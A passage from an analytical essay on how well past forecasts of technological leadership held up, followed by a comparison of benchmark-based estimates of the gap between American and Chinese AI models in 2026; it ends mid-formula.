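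ASPI's tracker is good evidence of where influential public research takes place. It doesn't measure secret or unpublished work, manufacturing skill, or whether a country's companies can sell what its scientists discover. The 2024 edition put China first in research on both advanced chips and space launch, yet Taiwan's TSMC still dominates AI chip-making, and the American company SpaceX launches far more into orbit than all of China's rockets combined. Chinese papers in these fields may be an early sign of future products, but the tracker doesn't show how often research leads to products or how long that takes.

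The tracker shows how wrong an assumption of no change can be. The United States lost first place in at least 53 of the 64 technologies in about sixteen years. One country's rise accounts for almost all of the change, as it does in Georgia Tech's scores.

### Solar panels, batteries and electric cars

Some forecasts of technological leadership were right. In November 2009 two American think tanks, the Breakthrough Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, published *Rising Tigers, Sleeping Giant*. They predicted that China, Japan and South Korea would dominate clean energy because their governments planned to invest about three times as much as the United States over five years. China now has more than 80% of the world's capacity at each main stage of making solar panels. In 2024 it produced about 70% of the world's electric cars and more than three-quarters of electric-car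 batteries.

The forecast was less accurate about the other two countries. South Korea became a major battery maker, but Japan, which had made nearly half of the world's solar cells in 2005, almost disappeared from that business. A forecaster who expected the 2005 leader in solar cells to stay ahead would have picked Japan.

China's own plans were also more reliable about direction than timing. In 2009 its leaders aimed to be able to make 500,000 hybrid and electric vehicles a year by the end of 2011, but customers in China bought only about 8,000 electric and plug-in cars that year. Well-informed people could also disagree about the Chinese carmaker BYD. In 2011 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, laughed when an interviewer suggested that BYD was a competitor. In 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

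These forecasts were still easier than those about intelligent computers. China was already the largest maker of solar cells in 2009, so the forecasters only had to predict that it would extend its lead. The basic product was known, and no scientific discovery was needed. Costs had fallen by about a fifth each time the world's cumulative production doubled, which favoured whoever built the most factories. The Chinese government could also create demand through subsidies and purchases by cities. A rival design could have made silicon panels worthless, but this was unlikely.

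State support alone was not enough. China's Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips with domestic production by 2025, but China fell far short. Chip-making depends on machines that only a few foreign companies can build, and the United States and its allies restricted sales of those machines to China. China's success in solar panels is therefore not enough to show that its industrial plans generally succeed.

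### Numerical weather prediction

Before computers, forecasters predicted the weather largely from experience. Numerical weather prediction instead divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses physical equations to calculate how the air in each part will change. An American-led team first did this by computer in 1950, taking about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) traces how five countries turned the method into a regular service.

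Britain was the last of five countries to begin operational computer weather forecasts, though it had looked like the strongest challenger in 1950. Its weather service had grown enormously during the war, and its engineers had built some of the first computers. Sweden began in 1954, the United States in 1955, Japan in 1959, Canada in 1963 and Britain in 1965.

The reasons would have been hard to foresee. The American team used a simplified model that happened to suit the weather of the eastern United States better than that of the Atlantic near Britain. British researchers preferred a more realistic model, which needed more computing power than they had. They borrowed other institutions' machines until 1959, then bought a British computer about one-fortieth as fast as the IBM machine that Japan's weather service installed that year. Sweden owed much of its early success to one person, the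 meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had moved back from the United States. Sweden built its own computer after learning in 1948 that American export controls would prevent it from buying one, and in 1953 this computer was briefly the fastest in the world.

A country can have a large lead in computing and still fall behind in a technology that depends on it, as the United States did in weather forecasting. American numerical forecasts began to outperform human forecasters around 1960, but the United States later lost its lead, and Yang reports that its weather models now perform worse than the European and British ones. He attributes this partly to computing power. In his comparison, the European centre's supercomputer was nearly four times as powerful as the US weather agency's, although other US government laboratories had the world's most powerful supercomputers.

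### Ding's argument about diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding offers a general explanation for why early leads so often disappoint. He argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, which eventually raise productivity in almost every industry. This takes decades because companies have to reorganise their work around the technology. The advantage goes to countries with many ordinary engineers who can adapt it, and with schools and technical standards that spread the skills. Ding criticises the idea that a country becomes the leading economy by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before others catch up.

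Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could put iron machinery to use. In the second, before the First World War, Germany dominated advanced chemicals, yet the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, partly because American universities trained far more software engineers.

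On Ding's theory, the people who feared Japan's memory chips made a reasonable forecast about one industry but drew the wrong conclusion about the whole economy. The theory could also make ten-year forecasts somewhat easier, because a country's stock of engineers changes more slowly than the lead in a new product, which can shift within months.

The timing of Japan's decline makes it weaker evidence than it seems for the theory that diffusion decides which country leads. Japan's long stagnation began when share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, but American productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995, when the gains from computers became visible in the statistics. Japan's challenge had therefore failed before diffusion could have done much to defeat it. Computing helps to explain why the United States pulled further ahead afterwards, but without the Japanese case, the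 evidence for the theory rests mainly on two cases from before 1914.

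## Studies that score many long-range forecasts at once

Some researchers have taken whole lists of old forecasts and scored every one they could check, to avoid relying on the forecasts that people happen to remember. The share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%, partly because they disagree about what counts as correct.

### Whether a technology arrived at all

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true down to "What were they thinking?" About 45% earned an average grade in the top two categories, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser,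 2016). The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than half in each of the other eight fields. He suggests that computing and communication technologies were already improving and getting cheaper in 1967, and that they continued to do so. This is encouraging for forecasting what AI models will be able to do. It helps less with forecasting which country will build the best ones, because cheaper computing benefits every country that can get it.

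Kahn and Wiener also appear to have been badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser thinks this means they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen. His best evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave probabilities of up to about 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were more likely than that. A forecaster who gave every item a 90% chance and saw 45% of them happen would have a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving every item 50%.

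Forecasts of military technology seem to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from a magazine article, a novel, a book and two defence studies. Ten US Army scientists graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber weapons, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

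But the test was easier to pass. A forecast earned full marks if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and fully tested a working system by 2020, was selling one, or was using one even experimentally. A system that appeared in 2005 counted as much as one that appeared in 2020. Kott and Perconti also left out technologies that none of the forecasters they studied had predicted, which they call a serious limitation. Both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory and concluded that such forecasts help managers choose long-term research, so they had some interest in a good result.

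They also told the graders to ignore which country had developed a technology, so the average would have been 0.76 whether all the successful systems had come from the United States or all had come from China.

Scores can depend heavily on the grader. The futurist Andy Hines judged that 49% of the items on Kahn and Wiener's list had clearly happened and another 25% were close, so a lenient grader could have reported 74%. He also notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil rated 78% of his own predictions as correct. Luu, an independent grader, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, though the two may not have graded the same predictions.

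### Whether it arrived on time

A forecast of who will lead in 2036 must also get the timing right. In 2013, Fye and colleagues counted a technology forecast as successful only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14% of longer ones did. A technology that arrived ten years early would usually fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's, so the 14% and the 76% are not comparable.

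Open Philanthropy then commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which covers forecasts made at least ten years ahead on technology and other subjects. It draws 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including United Nations projections and NASA plans. Mullins's team was able to check 435 of them, and 35% of those succeeded under the same 30% rule. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

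| Group | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| **By method** | | |
| Extending trends in data | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without much data | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |
| **By field** | | |
| Population | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 30% |
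| Economy | 91 | 18% |
| **By years ahead** | | |
| 10 | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 | 260 | 36% |

All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the poor result for experts is mostly evidence about one panel. The experts did slightly worse than random guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time, so their results don't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing. The statistical test failed to show that they were worse than chance, which doesn't mean they were better.

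Economic forecasts are the closest of these to forecasts of national leadership, and they had the lowest success rate, half that of technology forecasts. The methods used may partly explain this, since more than half of the economic forecasts used scenarios, one of the weaker methods.

Mullins found that events came earlier than predicted about as often as they came later. But this calculation covers only events that had happened by the time of the study, so it leaves out those that never happened, many of which were presumably predicted too optimistically. Errors that balance out across many subjects can also all be in the same direction within a single subject. Gadgil, Koomey and Craig reviewed the major forecasts of American energy use in the year 2000 and found that many were too high because forecasters had underestimated the importance of surprises, according to Berkeley Lab.

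Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Mullins's study and wrote Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting, advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. One reason is that Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. This works for inventions but is an odd way to score a forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The forecasts that could be checked may also differ from the rest. Mullins's team could not verify 43% of the forecasts that had seemed precise enough to assess. For example, they could not verify a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, because the count depends on where each city's boundary is drawn and the sources they found had no figures for exactly that year.

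Hardly any of these old forecasts came with a probability either, so a success rate of 35% doesn't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. Open Philanthropy points out that most of them had little reason to be careful, because nobody had arranged to check their forecasts.

### Experts against simple rules

Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults. Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 political experts for probabilities on precise questions, such as whether the share of a country's budget spent on defence would rise, fall or stay about the same. Because the possible answers covered every outcome, he could calculate what random guessing would have scored. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

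*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier findings that experts did better than random guessing but struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. On questions about changes of leader, policy and the economy, the experts also had trouble beating a rule that used only base rates. They knew far more about each country than the base rate reflected, but they often gave that extra knowledge too much weight.

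Most of the "long-term" forecasts in the book covered only the next three to five years. Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of these came due in 2022.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

For the longer forecasts, Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and in 1997 he also asked which would break up or have their borders change. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country.

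Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simple rules. One always predicted no change, and the other gave every country the true base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and years ahead | No change | True base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
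| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Expertise clearly helped with 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons. The experts gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average probabilities of 71–75%, compared with 51–54% from the non-experts, and all three countries tested weapons. The experts also gave lower probabilities to Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, which did not. Their largest error was giving 52% to Iran, which has not tested a weapon. One expert wrote in 1997 that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away from a bomb, and its first test came nine years later.

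Experts were no better than anyone else at forecasting border changes. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues accept the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that specialists can learn to check whether a country has the materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, but borders change for so many different reasons that knowing about Sudan helps little with Ukraine. Treisman expects expertise to be most useful where causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them.

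This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but there isn't much of it. The experts' success on nuclear weapons comes largely from three countries, and Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. Most answers were also easy. About 65% of all the probabilities were zero, and most of those were right because most countries never came close to change.

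The scoring also favoured people who dismissed rare disasters. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no such attack happened, but a single one would have put them behind. Forecasts of AI leadership have the same problem with a war over Taiwan. Forecasters who ignore that possibility will score better in every year without a war, whether or not they were right about the risk.

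### How accuracy falls with the horizon

The studies disagree about how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found a steep drop after ten years, while Mullins found no drop between ten-year forecasts and those of more than twenty years. The 30% rule may hide some of the decline, since it allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a thirty-year one. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule, so the difference probably also comes from the forecasts each team chose. Mullins included many population forecasts, which are easier to get right far ahead because most of the people who will be adults in twenty years have already been born.

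The Brier scores in the nuclear and border study rise with time, but so do the scores for always predicting no change, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. A fairer measure is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tetlock and colleagues report that for nuclear experts this fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25. It fell from 0.93 to 0.89 for non-experts, and from 0.86 to 0.75 on borders.

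Forecasting tournaments provide less evidence about ten-year forecasts than their reputation suggests. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, covered events one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants were roughly no better than chance at picking the likelier answer, according to unpublished results that Open Philanthropy describes. The project's best forecasters, known as superforecasters, did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Their skill might therefore extend to forecasts made years ahead, but nobody has tested it at ten years.

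Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most for forecasts 25 years out, probably because at that range their disagreements were mostly random error. Averaging removes random error but not errors that everyone shares.

### From whether to who

Most studies of technology forecasts score predictions about whether something will exist. This is easier to predict than who will lead, because a technology exists if any one of many teams succeeds. In 1967 someone could confidently forecast business computers without knowing whether IBM, a British company or a Japanese one would sell them.

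A forecast of whether America or China will lead in AI depends on the progress of both countries. If a forecaster makes unrelated errors of similar size about each, the error in the difference between them is about 1.4 times as large as either error. Some errors cancel out. For example, a forecaster who doesn't foresee a new training method that both countries adopt will misjudge the progress of each but may still predict the leader correctly.

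A ten-year forecast can be three years off and still succeed under the 30% rule. That margin is too wide to show who will lead when two countries are as close as the United States and China. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. With a gap that small, an eight-month error in forecasting either country is enough to reverse the order.

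Leadership can also change back, whereas a country that tests a nuclear weapon rarely gives it up. Suppose that only two countries compete and that the lead has the same chance, s, of changing hands each year. The chance that it changes hands at least once in t years is 1 − (1 − s)^t, but the chance that today's follower is ahead at the end is

½ × [1 − (1 − 2s)^t]

If the lead has a 5% chance of changing hands each year, it has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten years, but today's follower has only a 33% chance of being ahead at the end. If the yearly chance is 20%, those figures rise to 89% and almost 50%, so knowing who leads today is almost no help. Real rivalries aren't this regular, and a large lead is harder to overturn than a small one. Still, a forecaster needs some estimate of how often the lead changes hands, and studies of whether technologies arrived don't provide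 one.

The two sides also react to each other's progress, but such reactions can sometimes be predicted. The nuclear experts had to predict which countries the United States and others would persuade or force to stop, and they were mostly right. But they could draw on decades of experience with sanctions and treaties, while the United States first placed broad controls on AI chips in 2022.

Georgia Tech's High Tech Indicators are more relevant to the question of AI leadership, since they forecast countries' standing in technology. Over fourteen years, these forecasts were less accurate than assuming that nothing would change, and neither approach predicted China's rise.

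### Forecasting questions about the AI gap

Expert panels now regularly forecast developments in AI, but they focus more on what AI will do than on which country will lead. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One round in 2026 covered when artificial general intelligence will arrive and how AI will affect society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Other rounds have covered major risks from AI and the future of AI research.

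In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) posted a more direct question about China on Metaculus, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* The 136 forecasters gave an 83% chance of yes, and the question resolved as yes a year later, for a Brier score of 0.03. That is a good result, but the question was about whether a Chinese company would reach the frontier, not whether it would lead.

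Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) did ask for the size of the gap, measured as the time until a Chinese actor trains one too. Such a model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, about five times as many as GPT-4. The median answer was 11.6 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 6.6 to 16.1. However, only 14 people took part. The question also measures compute, so it could show a long lag even if Chinese companies matched American models sooner by training more efficiently.

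## How far apart American and Chinese AI are, by different measures

Any forecast of which country will lead in AI in 2036 starts from an estimate of how far apart the United States and China are now, and those estimates differ widely. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own test results, it was about two months behind the best American models. US government testers found it was about eight months behind.

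Some analysts measure the gap by comparing the test scores of the best American and Chinese models on the same day. Others estimate the lag, the number of months one country's models take to match a level of capability the other's have reached. A lag is easier to picture, but it depends on how fast models are improving. If American models start to improve twice as fast, the same difference in scores amounts to half as many months, so the lag can shrink while the difference in ability grows.

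### Epoch AI's seven months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of this index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model available and finding the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops at once. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the lag was more than eight months. By the same rule and Epoch AI's later scores,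 Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about five months behind in April 2026, though some of that apparent progress is due to the timing of releases.

The estimated gap also depends heavily on the rule for deciding when one model has matched another. In an analysis of January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This is close to a comparison of the two countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. The open models were four months behind on average if they counted as having caught up when the uncertainty in the scores left at least a 5% chance that they were better, and six months behind if their scores had to be higher. The same data could also support a gap of eight months, because the average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between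 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### CAISI's exam method

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability a, each task has a difficulty d, and the chance that the model solves the task is

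chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a))

CAISI's statisticians find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. They give equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They then convert ability into points, so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

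DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that DeepSeek's odds of solving a task were about one-fourteenth of GPT-5.5's. DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 39% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, and about 7% of the time on one that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

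The gap was very uneven across tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, mostly private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
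| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

A reader who saw only the first three rows would think that China had nearly caught up.

CAISI used the same method on GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cybersecurity, it matched a model from February, a lag of four months. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

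### Later results on hacking

Government testers pay particular attention to cybersecurity because a capable open-weight model can help attackers, and nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 did not take full control of a target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

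Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June, a lag of about four months. In July the institute had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and on 8 December it judged that the lag had stayed broadly the same since July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI cybersecurity index and estimates a slightly longer lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

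### Why 2.7% means little

Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", as China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) recalls, on the basis of the 2.7% American lead mentioned earlier. This figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores much like those of chess players, and the difference between two scores gives the expected win rate:

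expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

The American model led by 39 points, with both scores near 1,500. That lead implied an expected win rate of about 56%, where 50% would mean the two models were evenly matched.

Of these two figures, only the 56% is meaningful. The 2.7% comes from dividing one Arena score by another, and Arena's scale, like Celsius, has an arbitrary zero. If Arena had set every score 1,000 points lower, the same votes would have produced a gap of about 8%.

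A 56% win rate shows that people only slightly preferred the American model's answers. But many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, and comparing two short replies reveals little about how either model would perform on a day's work. The two scales convert points into odds in the same way, so these limits probably explain much of the difference between Arena's 39 points and CAISI's 460. They may also explain why Stanford reported that American and Chinese models had swapped first place several times since early 2025, while Epoch AI ranked an American model first throughout that period.

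Percentages of correct answers at least have a real zero, but they make differences near the top of the scale look small. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, but DeepSeek made about twice as many mistakes.

### How the gap grew from 3 points to 18

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, also reports the gap as a percentage. The gap fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in October that the gap had fallen to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. Two months later, another widely used measure showed the largest gap of the year.

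That measure is an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index on 24 October. On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index with different tests, and the same two models scored 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and 57 (GPT-6 Astra). Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader had widened from 3 points to 12.

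The new version gave more weight to long tasks and to tests with private questions or answers. In one of them, which has models carry out scientific research on a computer, GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Another equally defensible choice of weights would have produced a smaller gap.

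American companies then released stronger models in November. By 8 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. No Chinese model was in the top ten. The gap had grown from 4 points in January to 18. It narrowed by one point under the old tests, widened by nine when the tests changed, and then by six more as new models came out. Most of the increase came from the change of tests, but the last six points, gained in six weeks on the same tests, reflect real American progress.

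Anyone choosing among these headline figures could have said that China was 3% behind in October and 28% behind in December. On the same day in December, AISI reported that the lag in cybersecurity had hardly changed.

| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 2023–25 | 7 months on average |
| Arena votes, in Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | 39 points, or a 56% win rate |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | April 2026 | about 2 months |
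| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| AISI, on Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability | October 2026 | about 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis, old tests | October 2026 | 3 points |
| Artificial Analysis, new tests | December 2026 | 18 points |

### Why the measures disagree

The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek chose the tests in its own report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing the results. Companies can train their models to do well on public tests, and the questions may also end up in the training data. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, so an index built on public tests probably understates the gap. However, outsiders can't check whether the questions on private tests are fair.

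CAISI also has an interest in the answer. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which administers the controls on chip exports to China, and a large gap suggests that those controls are working. But CAISI took some care to be fair. It reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly, and it said GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it was released. Epoch AI has no comparable stake, and its range of four to eight months for early 2026 overlaps with CAISI's results. CAISI's interest therefore probably explains much less of the disagreement than the choice of tests does.

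Chinese experts also disagree with one another. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily, thinks DeepSeek's breakthrough cut China's lag from two or three years to two or three months. Epoch AI's index never showed a lag of more than 14 months, so he probably overstates the change. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research academy, considers Chinese models broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker at difficult reasoning and tool use, which is close to what CAISI found.

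All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI points out that leading American companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true gap may be larger than the comparisons show. Chinese companies may hold models back too, and nobody outside the companies knows which country is holding back more.

The amount of computing a tester pays for can affect a score as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the new Artificial Analysis index at its highest effort setting, which cost about $10 a task, and 35 at its lowest, which cost about $1. The lower score is below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46, so comparing models at equal cost can rank them differently from comparing their best scores. In April, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests. By December the Chinese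 price advantage had largely gone. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 a task, according to Huxiu, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

Chinese companies also train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. Chan describes it as one of the ways they cope with having less compute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributes some to DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. Distillation makes a small lag weaker evidence that China is about to take the lead, because a company that relies on copying can follow closely for years but would have no stronger model to copy once it was ahead. American companies are also making their models harder to copy, so the lag could grow even if Chinese research keeps improving.

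A comparison of each country's best model also doesn't show how many companies could build one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. During 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax each released a model that testers ranked first among Chinese models. China's position therefore depends less on any single company, but having more companies does not by itself narrow the gap between the best Chinese and American models.

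### Compute, research and use

The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If American compute has doubled about every seven months, as the world total has, the United States had China's present amount about 20 months ago. Chinese models are much less than 20 months behind, so Chinese companies must be making up the difference by using more efficient methods, distilling other models or devoting a larger share of their compute to leading models.

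A national total doesn't show how much compute the best developers have. Epoch AI explains that much of the world's AI compute serves companies other than the top laboratories or does other work, such as recommending videos. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times the compute of the AI research team at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and at least 36 times DeepSeek's. The ratio of seven therefore understates DeepSeek's disadvantage and slightly overstates ByteDance's.

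American policy could change the ratio quickly. In October 2025 the US government was reportedly considering letting Nvidia sell its B30A chip to China. The chip was expected to have half the performance of the B300 at half the price, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the American think tank IFP. A Chinese company could have matched the computing power of B300s for the same money by buying twice as many B30As.

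China's lead in research is largest in patents. In 2023 China received about 70% of AI patent grants, but it produced about 23% of AI publications and received about 23% of citations, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Since its shares of publications and citations were about equal, the average Chinese paper was cited about as often as the average paper worldwide. China's total output is therefore weaker evidence of leading work than its 41 papers among the 100 most cited in 2024. Published research spreads to both countries, so this lead may do little to widen or close the gap in models.

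Which country leads in AI use depends on whose use is counted. Microsoft's estimates, described earlier, suggest that a smaller share of people use AI in China than in America. Yet developers elsewhere use Chinese models heavily. On OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models from many companies, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October 2026. It processed about 85 trillion tokens, the word fragments by which companies measure AI use. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash ranked third. OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, and its figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. A capable Chinese model can also fail to become popular. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month.

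### A lag that changes at random

A simple calculation shows what a lag of seven months implies for a ten-year forecast. Suppose that the lag changes by a random amount each year, with no trend, and that each change is independent of the last. If the changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s months, the total change after t years has a standard deviation of s√t. China is ahead if the lag has fallen below zero. Starting from a lag of L months, the chance of that is

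chance that the order has reversed = Φ(−L ÷ (s√t))

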